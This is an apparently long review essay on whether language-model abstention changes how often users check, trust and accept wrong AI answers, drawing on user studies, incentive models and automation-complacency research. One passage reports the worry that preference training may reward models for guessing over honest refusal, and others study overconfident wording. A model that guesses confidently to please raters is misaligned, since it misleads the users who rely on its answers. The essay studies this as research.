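If the user in the example is better off, it may seem wrong to call the extra accepted errors a problem. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) makes a similar point with an AI that is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. A person with perfectly accurate beliefs does best by accepting this AI's answers unchecked, but still scores 0.15 on a measure that counts accepted errors. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the difference between the expected result of what a person did and that of the best available choice.

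The two measures can rank situations differently. In Biswas's simulations, people with a poor AI and hard tasks accepted the most errors (a score of 0.28), but their regret was moderate (0.167) because they would have done badly alone too. With a good AI and hard tasks, people accepted fewer errors (0.119) but had the highest regret (0.441). In the worked example, each of the 51 accepted false answers counts as over-reliance if the term means accepting something wrong. But the user checks at least as much as the error rate and the stakes warrant, and has no regret in Biswas's sense.

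This defence of checking less assumes that the user bears the whole loss. Suppose instead that a clerk copies the answers into patients' records, and each accepted error costs the clerk 100 and the patient another 200. The clerk's own costs haven't changed, so the clerk still stops checking once the system starts abstaining. The combined cost to clerk and patient then rises from 11.6 per answer to 18, whereas it would have fallen to 9.8 if the clerk had kept checking.

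Huang and colleagues show that this conflict can arise without any bias or false belief. In their main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. Raising the AI's accuracy to 70% can reduce the value the employer gets from workers who are quick at the task but poor at checking, because they hand the AI work they would otherwise have done themselves.

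Employers could pay people to keep checking, but this gets more expensive as errors get rarer. With the catch rate and checking cost from the example, the bonus for each correct answer would have to be more than 74 to make checking worthwhile at an error rate of 12%. The threshold rises to 148 at 6% and almost 890 at 1%. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment scheme based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

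They propose planting false outputs among the real ones and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. This could work for paid reviewers if they can't tell the planted errors from the others. It is hardly an option for a public chatbot, which would have to give false medical advice to people who might follow it.

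Checking less is also a mistake if the user believes the error rate is lower than it is. Suppose the system withholds 150 answers at random. It then gives 102 false answers out of 850, so the error rate is still 12%. A user who takes the abstentions as a sign of care, and believes the rate has fallen to 6%, stops checking and accepts all 102. The user's average loss per answer is then 12 instead of 9.2. This calculation can't establish whether abstentions change people's beliefs in this way.

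If 6% of a model's answers are false and the user believes only 3% are, but checking isn't worthwhile at either rate, the mistake does no harm. It would become harmful if the stakes rose, for example if the user moved from trivia to questions about medication without reconsidering whether to check.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find much the same distinction in a model of a worker who divides limited time among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves their joint result, because the worker can spend the time saved on other projects. If the worker overrates the AI, a better AI makes the joint result worse over some range. Underrating it only slows the improvement. The model does not include abstention, but an abstention method that makes people overrate a system could produce the same loss.

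False beliefs may also be hard to correct once people stop checking. Biswas's model assumes that people learn whether an answer is true only by checking it, and that unchecked answers tend to seem better than they are. A user who sensibly stops checking at an error rate of 6% may therefore not notice if a new version of the language model brings it back to 12%. Occasional checks would thus be worthwhile even when no single check justifies the effort.

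### The cost of right answers withheld

The comparison of 9.2 with 6 leaves out the 150 questions that the system declined in the example, where it withheld 69 false answers and 81 right ones. The user's total cost for the answers given fell from 9,200 to 5,100, a saving of 4,100. But the user now has to find the 150 missing answers elsewhere or do without them. The user is better off than with a system that always answers only if this costs less than about 27 per question on average.

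The harm from declining to answer depends heavily on the circumstances. Someone who can phone a pharmacist loses little when an assistant declines a question about ibuprofen, but someone in pain at night with no one to ask may lose a lot, and may guess. That guess could be worse than the answer the system withheld, and a count of the system's false answers wouldn't include the error.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) offers a way to include these costs. It analyses a choice between accepting a draft, rejecting it and paying for a thorough check, where *w* is the chance that the draft is right. Suppose that accepting a false draft costs 100, rejecting a right one costs 25, and a check that catches every error costs 8. The expected costs are

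- accept: 100(1 − *w*)
- reject: 25*w*
- check: 8.

If nobody can check the answers, it is best to reject every draft answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If someone can, it is best to reject only those below 32%, check those between 32% and 92%, and accept the rest. A system whose users can and do check should therefore abstain much less than one whose users can't, and pass on many doubtful answers with a request to check them. But if users ignore the request, this policy lets through many errors that a stricter one would have stopped.

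### Risk compensation

People who check a system less because it has become safer are engaging in risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when a safety measure reduces a risk. The standard example is drivers who go faster because they are wearing a seat belt. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI and warns developers not to mistake better performance for greater safety.

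*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the two main explanations for risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman treated it in 1975 as a rational trade-off between safety and other goods, much like the checking rule. Gerald Wilde suggested in 1982 that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to maintain it.

These explanations make different predictions about abstention. In the worked example, the user at first accepted 12 false answers in 1,000, or 1.2%. Someone with a target of 1.2% would check less after the error rate halved, but only until they were again accepting false answers 1.2% of the time, or about 10 in 850 answers. Wilde's theory predicts that compensation can cancel the benefit but not reverse it, as long as people perceive the risk correctly. Under the checking rule, by contrast, the share of accepted false answers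 can jump to 6%.

The evidence for risk compensation is mixed. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of the idea in HIV prevention, notes that later work showed that Peltzman's own results on car safety standards were wrong. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews research on cycle helmets, including one study in which men rode faster with a helmet and another in which helmets made no difference to speed. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries and found limited evidence of any negative effect.

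In a 2000 review, James Hedlund concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, and named four factors that influence it: how visible the safety measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. By these criteria, compensation seems fairly likely when a language model abstains, because users see the system decline, may overestimate what that achieves, find checking answers tedious and can stop doing it whenever they like. But nearly all the research on risk compensation concerns injury and illness, so it can suggest what to look for in users of language models but not how large the effect will be.

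Male circumcision partly protects men against HIV, but its effect on the number of infections also depends on who changes their behaviour. Randomised trials found little or no increase in risky sex among circumcised men, according to *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, although the health education the men received may have helped. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* modelled a programme that would prevent 11,200 infections. If condom use fell by 10 percentage points among the newly circumcised men alone, the programme would lose only about a tenth of its benefit. If condom use also fell among men who already had some form of foreskin cut, and so gained no new protection, there would be 4,120 more infections than without the programme.

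An abstention method could have a similar side effect if users also stop checking answers on subjects where it removes hardly any errors.

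## How often people accept wrong AI answers

Under the break-even condition, whether an abstention method can backfire depends on what share of false answers users already accept. In recent experiments, people without specialist knowledge accepted roughly 70% to 80% of false answers to difficult questions. At that rate, a method that removes a third of the false answers can't increase the number accepted, even if users accept all the rest. But these experiments gave people little chance to reject more false answers, and professionals can behave differently.

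### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People could avoid many false answers without checking anything if those answers looked less convincing than true ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell true answers from false ones. The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a language model's response and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence ranged from low to high, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

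Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also describe a calibration gap, meaning that the models' internal probabilities matched their actual accuracy much better than participants' estimates did.

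Participants seem to have judged answers partly by length, since longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who thought they knew a topic well enough to score above 50% on it were about as bad at spotting GPT-3.5's mistakes as those who expected to score less.

These results are all ratings. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also measured behaviour by asking participants for their own answer after they had seen the model's. The two answers matched in 82% of cases. In the other 18%, the model was right 39% of the time. Since the models' overall accuracy was about 50%, these figures imply that participants accepted about 78% of the false answers and 86% of the right ones. When participants disagreed with the model, they were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing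 with it.

The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), used old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but people still see only the text, not the probabilities behind it.

Abstention can help because a model's internal confidence contains information that users can't get from its explanations. A method based on that confidence can withhold wrong answers that users would not have caught.

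Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't necessarily help people choose a better one. When the wording of the model's explanations matched its confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers didn't improve. They had to choose one of four options and mostly didn't know a better one.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured acceptance more directly. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each one, using responses the researchers had produced with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources,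 both or neither. Participants could follow the links but had agreed not to search the web.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. Averaged over the four formats, participants accepted about 77% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, so they were no better than chance at telling them apart.

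The choice of questions partly explains this poor result. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly without help, so many people in the main study would have been wrong on their own. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 22% of participants answered correctly. If 45% would have been right on their own, Theta misled about half of those people. That is a large effect, but much smaller than one might infer from the 78% acceptance rate.

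Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

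Most participants (189 of 308) also never clicked a link to a source, while 45 clicked at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Their 63% error rate is more surprising, since the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate.

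In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions while talking freely with ChatGPT. They ended up agreeing with its first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 when it was wrong. The researchers then had them retry the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Participants changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. The study is too small for a reliable estimate, but there was no sign that free conversation protects people from false answers.

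### Confident wording in four languages

People may also decide whether to rely on an answer based on how it begins. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited three groups of 45 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions and only the opening words of a model's response, such as "I think it's...". They said whether they would rely on the response or look up the answer.

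When the opening expressed strong certainty, people chose to rely on it about 65% of the time on average. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Models hedge more in Japanese, but people were also more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese than in English, which cancelled out the protection from the extra hedging.

Participants in this experiment saw only the openings of responses, so the researchers estimated how often people would accept a wrong answer. They multiplied the share of confident openings that people relied on by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o in English, this gives 66.3% × 11.3%, or about 7.5%. The estimate is 11.7% for GPT-4o in Japanese and 55% for a small Llama model in Japanese.

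Whether these figures show over-reliance is debatable. If GPT-4o's confident English answers are right almost 89% of the time, relying on one for a trivia question instead of looking up the answer can be sensible. About 70% of the small Llama model's confident Japanese answers were wrong, so relying on them would be a clear mistake, but participants could not know which model they were dealing with.

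Rathi and colleagues report that people rely even more on plain answers ("The answer is...") than on emphatic ones. A system that usually answers plainly and sometimes declines would therefore give many of its remaining errors in the form that people most readily accept.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Steyvers and Kim and their colleagues made people choose an answer. Outside an experiment, people who don't know the answer can leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to an AI changes how often people decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose these questions because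 the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

In the experiment with the largest effect, which had 310 participants, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. Across several experiments combined, accuracy in the groups with no money at stake fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. In that experiment, the AI reduced the share of questions people declined from 17% to 1%. People without AI may have declined fewer questions there than in the 310-person experiment because having to state their confidence encouraged them to guess.

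A later experiment with 843 people shows which answers replaced "I don't know". Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for declining to answer. In the table, wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two columns from the total.

| Per 100 questions | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
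| No AI, no money at stake | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| No AI, money at stake | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI available, money at stake | 8 | 16 | 76 |

With no money at stake, people with access to the AI gave 87 wrong answers per 100 questions. People without it gave about 40, so only the other 47 can fairly be attributed to the AI. Those 47 reflect a net drop of 30 in "I don't know" answers and 17 in right answers.

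Having money at stake helped participants a little. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and gave more right answers. But they would still have done far better without the AI. Under the payment rule, people with access to the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

Having the AI available did not detectably weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline in any of the three experiments that tested this, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, much as summaries do in search engines. The advice reduced the share of questions declined from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it, so this drop doesn't depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

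The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues show that wrong advice does a lot of harm when people can't recognise it, but they don't show that people overlooked signs that it was wrong. The researchers argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and participants didn't know which model they were using. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so someone used to those models would have had some reason to follow the advice.

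The fall in accuracy is also largely due to the choice of questions, since an AI that was usually right could have raised accuracy instead. The researchers say nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is mostly correct. That case matters most for abstention, because abstention methods are meant to make the answers a model does give mostly correct.

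### Rejecting right answers

People also reject many correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected between 20% and 33% of Theta's correct answers, depending on the format. By the estimate above, Steyvers and colleagues' participants rejected about 14%. Of the people who explained their decisions to Kim and colleagues, 28 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answers when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. Half of the answers they rejected in these cases were correct.

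Before language models, the more familiar finding was that people relied too little on advice. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when going halfway would make them more accurate. They find it striking that their own participants deferred so much more.

The difference may come from how much people know. People usually have their own view when estimating a quantity, but few remember trivia such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Steyvers and colleagues took their questions from a set on which people without special training score about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, by contrast, judged CVs for a living, and most of their mistakes came from rejecting good recommendations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in tasks, pay and the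 kind of AI.

If expertise does make people less likely to accept false answers, the high acceptance rates in the trivia experiments are weak evidence about professionals. A specialist who accepts only 30% of false answers is in a much riskier part of the break-even table than a layperson who accepts 80%.

### Checking less as errors become rarer

Effective abstention makes errors rarer, which may make people less vigilant. None of these experiments with language models could test this, because none varied how often the model was wrong. Errors were also common in the controlled experiments that showed people full answers, where more than a third of the answers were false.

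When errors are rarer, users have fewer chances to learn that the system makes them. In the earlier example of a user who asks 1,000 questions, the share of answers that were false fell from 12% to 6% after the system began to abstain. That raises the chance of getting 20 answers in a row with no error from about 8% to about 29%. Many users of the system that abstains will therefore see a long run of correct answers before their first false one, and the run will seem even longer to users who don't notice that first error.

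Researchers have studied over-reliance on automation for decades. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision aid can fail for the first time after a run of correct advice. It can give wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, or it can give no advice, in which case a person who has stopped paying attention may miss the problem. A false answer from a language model is the first kind of failure, and an abstention is a milder version of the second because the model explicitly declines to answer.

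*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from earlier studies that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The trivia experiments gave people one question at a time and no other tasks, so busy users may miss more errors than the participants did.

In studies of visual search, people who look for targets in images, as baggage screeners do, miss a larger share of them when targets are rare. Checking an assistant's answers for mistakes is somewhat similar, but a screener's whole job is to find the target, while a person who asks an assistant a question mainly wants the answer.

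Automation researchers also describe a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall farther. The more of a task automation does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supports both parts, with average rank correlations between degree of automation and performance of 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. Performance after a breakdown seemed most likely to suffer when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the man on warfarin, an assistant that explains how ibuprofen affects bleeding would be analysing information, while one that tells him he can take it would be choosing an action.

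Researchers disagree about whether the effect extends to experts doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator and didn't find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that this was not a fair test, but concede that the 18 experiments did not involve real operators in complex settings. The effect is better established for volunteers in laboratories than for professionals at work.

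Even where it holds, the lumberjack effect is only indirect evidence about abstention, because it concerns how much of the work a system does, while an abstention method changes how often the system is wrong. The breakdowns in the meta-analysis were also complete, so people had to do the task by hand. In that way they are more like questions a system declines than false answers it gives.

When wrong answers become rarer, people can accept a larger share of them without becoming less attentive. Suppose that 25% of explanations for wrong answers contradict themselves, as in Kim and colleagues' materials, and 5% of explanations for right answers do. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer with a contradictory explanation has an 83% chance of being wrong, and a careful reader should reject it. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the chance is 21%. A reader who notices the contradiction but can't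 check the answer should then accept it, provided that rejecting a right answer would do as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The man on warfarin has much more to lose by accepting a wrong answer, so a 21% chance of error would be ample reason for him to phone a pharmacist.

To find out whether people have become less vigilant, researchers need to measure effort as well as acceptance. The closest available evidence is Dell'Acqua's finding that the recruiters worked faster with the more accurate AI. But even that AI was wrong about 15% of the time, so the experiment can't show what happens when errors are rare. The recruiters also knew how accurate their AI was, whereas people who use an abstaining system may have to guess its accuracy from the questions it declines.

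## Whether abstention makes people trust the remaining answers more

A useful abstention method gives people a good reason to trust the remaining answers somewhat more. How much more depends on what share of the false answers the method catches, which users usually have to guess.

Suppose a system would answer 200 of 1,000 questions falsely, and its developer adds an abstention method that withholds only false answers. If the method catches 90% of them, 20 of the remaining 820 answers are false, or 2.4%. If it catches 50%, 100 of the remaining 900 are false, or 11.1%. In either case, users are right to trust the answers more than before, when 20% were false. But a user who assumes the method catches 90% of false answers when it catches only 50% will think errors are less than a quarter as common as they are.

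In general, if a share *e* of the draft answers is false and a share *m* of the false ones gets past the method, the remaining error rate is

*em* / (1 − *e* + *em*).

A user can't work out *m* by counting abstentions. In the example, if the method catches 90% of the false answers, the system declines 180 questions and 2.4% of its remaining answers are false. But real methods withhold right answers too. If a method withheld 100 false answers and 80 right ones, the system would also decline 180 questions, but 100 of its 820 remaining answers, or 12.2%, would be false. The user couldn't tell the two methods apart.

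Abstentions can also be a reason to trust a system less. Suppose a user expects 5% of answers to be false, then sees the system decline 180 of 1,000 questions, and believes that it withholds only false answers. If the user thinks the system catches 90% of its false answers, it must have drafted 200 of them, and 2.4% of the remaining answers are false. If the user thinks it catches half, it must have drafted 360, and 22% of the remaining answers are false. The same abstentions should raise the user's trust in the first case and greatly lower it in the second. The man on warfarin, who has seen only two abstentions and one answer, has even less evidence to judge by.

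### Headlines without a warning label

The closest precedent comes from research on false news, where fact-checkers can label only some of the false headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) suggested that readers may take a missing label to mean that fact-checkers have verified the headline, and called the resulting rise in belief the implied truth effect.

Their mathematical model shows that even a perfectly rational reader would respond this way. The reader starts with estimates of how likely the headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it, and how often fact-checkers make mistakes. The reader then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Whatever the starting estimates, a warning label lowers belief in the headline and the lack of one raises it.

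For example, suppose a reader thinks a headline has a 50% chance of being true. The reader also believes that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and never make mistakes, so a true headline never gets a warning and a false one gets a warning half the time. If the headline has no warning, the chance that it is true is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. The calculation for abstention is the same, with the answers given in place of unlabelled headlines. The reader goes wrong only by overestimating how many headlines fact-checkers examine or how accurate the fact-checkers are.

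Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea in two studies. In 2017 they showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. Participants rated each headline's accuracy on a four-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

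In 2019 the researchers asked 1,568 people which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. All had said they were willing to share political content on social media. The researchers told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined 75% of the headlines. For one group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had the word "FALSE" stamped across the picture in red.

| | No headlines labelled | Headline labelled false | Headline unlabelled, others labelled |
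|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy, false headlines (2017) | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.229 |
| Rated accuracy, true headlines (2017) | 0.530 | – | 0.542 |
| Would share, false headlines (2019) | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Would share, true headlines (2019) | 40.9% | – | 44.5% |

The effect on accuracy ratings was real but tiny. If the ratings are treated as probabilities, belief in an unlabeled headline rose from 22% to 23%, whereas a reader who knew that half of the false headlines carried a label should have raised it to about 36%. The researchers suspect that many participants missed the labels or did not understand them. When they asked some of the participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

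The effect on sharing was much larger, perhaps because the stamp was hard to miss and the instructions explained the checking. It also disappeared when the researchers labelled verified headlines as true, as the model predicts. However, the participants only said what they would share.

Even in the second study, the labels reduced the overall number of false headlines that participants would have shared, from about 4.8 of 16 to 3.4. If the two effects stayed the same size regardless of how many headlines were labeled, labels would increase the sharing of false headlines only when fewer than about a third of the false headlines had one. The real threshold is probably lower, because readers should infer less from a missing label when labels are rare.

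Fact-check labels on headlines are an imperfect comparison for abstention. Fact-checkers may never have looked at an unlabelled headline, whereas a typical abstention method scores every draft. Readers can therefore be wrong about whether a headline was checked, while users of an abstaining system are more likely to be wrong about how well the check works. Readers also see the false headline next to its label, so they know what kind of error the fact-checkers catch, but users don't see the answers that a system withholds.

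### Ratings of trust and accuracy

Experiments with AI systems have mostly asked people to rate a system or its answers. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, had 108 people read 30 short phrases and decide whether each described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear, and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated assistant suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous phrases, it always suggested the right label, always suggested the wrong one or always abstained, depending on the participant's group.

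Afterwards, participants rated the system's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.72 for the system that abstained, 5.78 for the one that was always right and 5.88 for the one that was wrong on every ambiguous phrase. These differences, and those in ratings of competence and overall performance, could easily be due to chance.

The experiment provides little evidence that abstention leaves trust unchanged. Participants gave a system that was wrong a third of the time about the same rating as one that was never wrong, so the ratings evidently didn't reflect how reliable the systems were. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a difference of half a point. Every suggestion the abstaining system made was correct, so there were no errors for people to accept.

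The experiment is more informative about the errors that abstention prevents. On the ambiguous phrases, people chose the right label 76% of the time when the system suggested it, 69% when the system abstained and 42% when it suggested the wrong one. By these figures, abstaining on such phrases gives better results unless the system's suggestions would be right more than about 79% of the time. Yet 56% of the people who got wrong suggestions said the suggestions hadn't influenced them.

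Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, found a clear increase in trust when false statements were removed from a text. They had 148 IBM employees read short biographies by ChatGPT in which 43% of the facts were wrong. One group read the biographies unchanged. For another, the researchers cut every fact that human reviewers had labelled false and marked the gaps with dots in brackets, which is a form of partial abstention. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.22 in the first group and 3.87 in the second. Ratings of the biographies' correctness were 3.15 and 3.77.

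This increase may well have been justified. The cuts removed every labelled error, and participants could compare each biography with the person's Wikipedia page. Results from two other groups suggest that people were responding to better content and not to signs of caution:

- For one group, the researchers replaced the false facts with vague ones, such as "another country" instead of "Paris", and left no visible gaps. Trust was again 3.87.
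- For the other, they left the errors in and highlighted them in orange. Trust was 3.23, almost the same as when the errors had no highlighting.

People showed more trust when the errors were removed, whether or not they could see that something was missing. Accurately flagging the errors did not increase their trust.

The people who trusted the system more checked it about as often as those who read the unchanged biographies, opening the Wikipedia link 59% of the time compared with 58%. But after each biography, participants had to judge whether a particular statement was true, which gave them an immediate reason to look it up. If the statement was false, the researchers had already cut it from the biography, so they couldn't test whether people would accept an error that the cuts had missed. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to flawed AI systems. Any real abstention method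 is flawed, because it misses some errors.

In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 US residents each saw 18 everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow chewing gum. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance. Some participants got nine true answers and nine false ones. For others, two or four refusals replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the answers each participant got were false.

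Participants rated the accuracy of false answers at an average of 3.06 on a five-point scale when the system never refused. In the four groups whose system sometimes refused, the averages ranged from 3.05 to 3.16. True answers averaged 3.98 without refusals and between 3.86 and 3.92 with them. Refusals didn't affect how confident people thought the AI was in its answers either.

The largest increase for false answers was 0.10 points, with a margin of error of about 0.18, which rules out an average increase of more than about 0.3 points. For comparison, the gap between true and false answers was about 0.8 points.

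But the refusals in this experiment were no better than chance at screening out wrong answers, and nobody told participants how the system decided when to refuse. They had no good reason to trust the remaining answers more, and they didn't. They may have noticed that the answers were no better than usual, or they may never have thought to infer anything from the refusals; the experiment can't show which. Because the questions came in random order, it also can't show whether people are more likely to believe an answer that comes straight after a refusal, as the man on warfarin did.

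An average can also hide an effect on a minority. In the first headline study, only about a fifth of the people asked took a missing label to mean that fact-checkers had verified the headline. If a fifth of Nahar and colleagues' participants had made a similar inference and therefore rated false answers half a point higher, the average would have risen by 0.1 points, which their experiment was too small to detect.

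### Satisfaction with false answers

Nahar and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with each response. In every group that encountered refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals. They rated their satisfaction with false answers about one and a half points higher than with refusals on a five-point scale, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

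People didn't know which answers were false, and on average they rated the false ones near the middle of the accuracy scale, so this result doesn't mean that they knowingly preferred a false answer to none. An answer that may well be right is often more useful than no answer if acting on a wrong one does little harm. In this experiment a wrong answer did no harm, but people might rate the two responses differently if they had to take a drug based on the answer.

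The ratings could still affect how models behave. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and Nahar and colleagues warn that this may reward a guess over an honest refusal. Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining create a similar incentive, but this one would come from users.

Giving a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, made refusals more acceptable when they were rare. In the groups that got two refusals, average satisfaction with them was 1.23 without a reason and 1.91 with one. In the groups that got four, the averages were 1.24 and 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. People's overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it refused zero, two or four times.

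The exception was people with a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Those well above average on this trait rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, with a gap of 0.72 points between their accuracy ratings for the two, compared with 0.93 for people well below average. The users most likely to choose a system that never abstains may therefore be among those least able to spot its mistakes.

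### Whether people act on the advice

Wolczynski and colleagues measured how 455 people used an AI's advice in eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their choice. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones, and the AI only recommended good ones.

One group got advice on every decision. For the other group, the AI abstained on two randomly chosen decisions out of the first six and showed the message "No advice available." The researchers told this group that the AI offered recommendations only when they would be highly valuable, and that the recommendations reflected "high-confidence, high-value input". They then counted how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

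| Recommendations accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| All participants | 64.3% | 64.4% |

Overall, abstention made no difference. The bottom row, which weights the two types of participant by their numbers, is almost the same in both groups. But the effect differed between the 115 people who considered themselves expert and everyone else, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.016). The fall of about 5 percentage points among everyone else, taken alone, could be due to chance. People's response to abstention varied with how expert they thought they were, but their actual accuracy on the decisions didn't predict it.

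Among the self-perceived experts, abstention seems mainly to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted helpful advice. When their own first choice was wrong, those who experienced abstention accepted the advice 60.6% of the time before the first abstention and 67.2% later. Over the same period, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among those who always got advice.

The experiment's design may explain this decline. When the AI abstained for one group, it recommended that the other group switch to the second good option, even if a participant had already chosen the first. People who always got advice therefore saw the AI disagree with them about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the others. Someone who is confident in a good choice may stop listening to an adviser who keeps suggesting something else.

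Wolczynski and colleagues considered this explanation and found no support for it. Among the 55 self-perceived experts who always got advice, those who met more disagreement did not accept less advice later. But with so few people, the margin of error is wide enough that two extra disagreements could account for the whole gap. All 55 had also received the two extra recommendations to switch, so comparing them with each other could not show what would have happened without those recommendations. Part of the apparent effect of abstention could therefore come from sparing people needless advice. A real abstention method might do the same, but only if it withheld the advice that users found needless.

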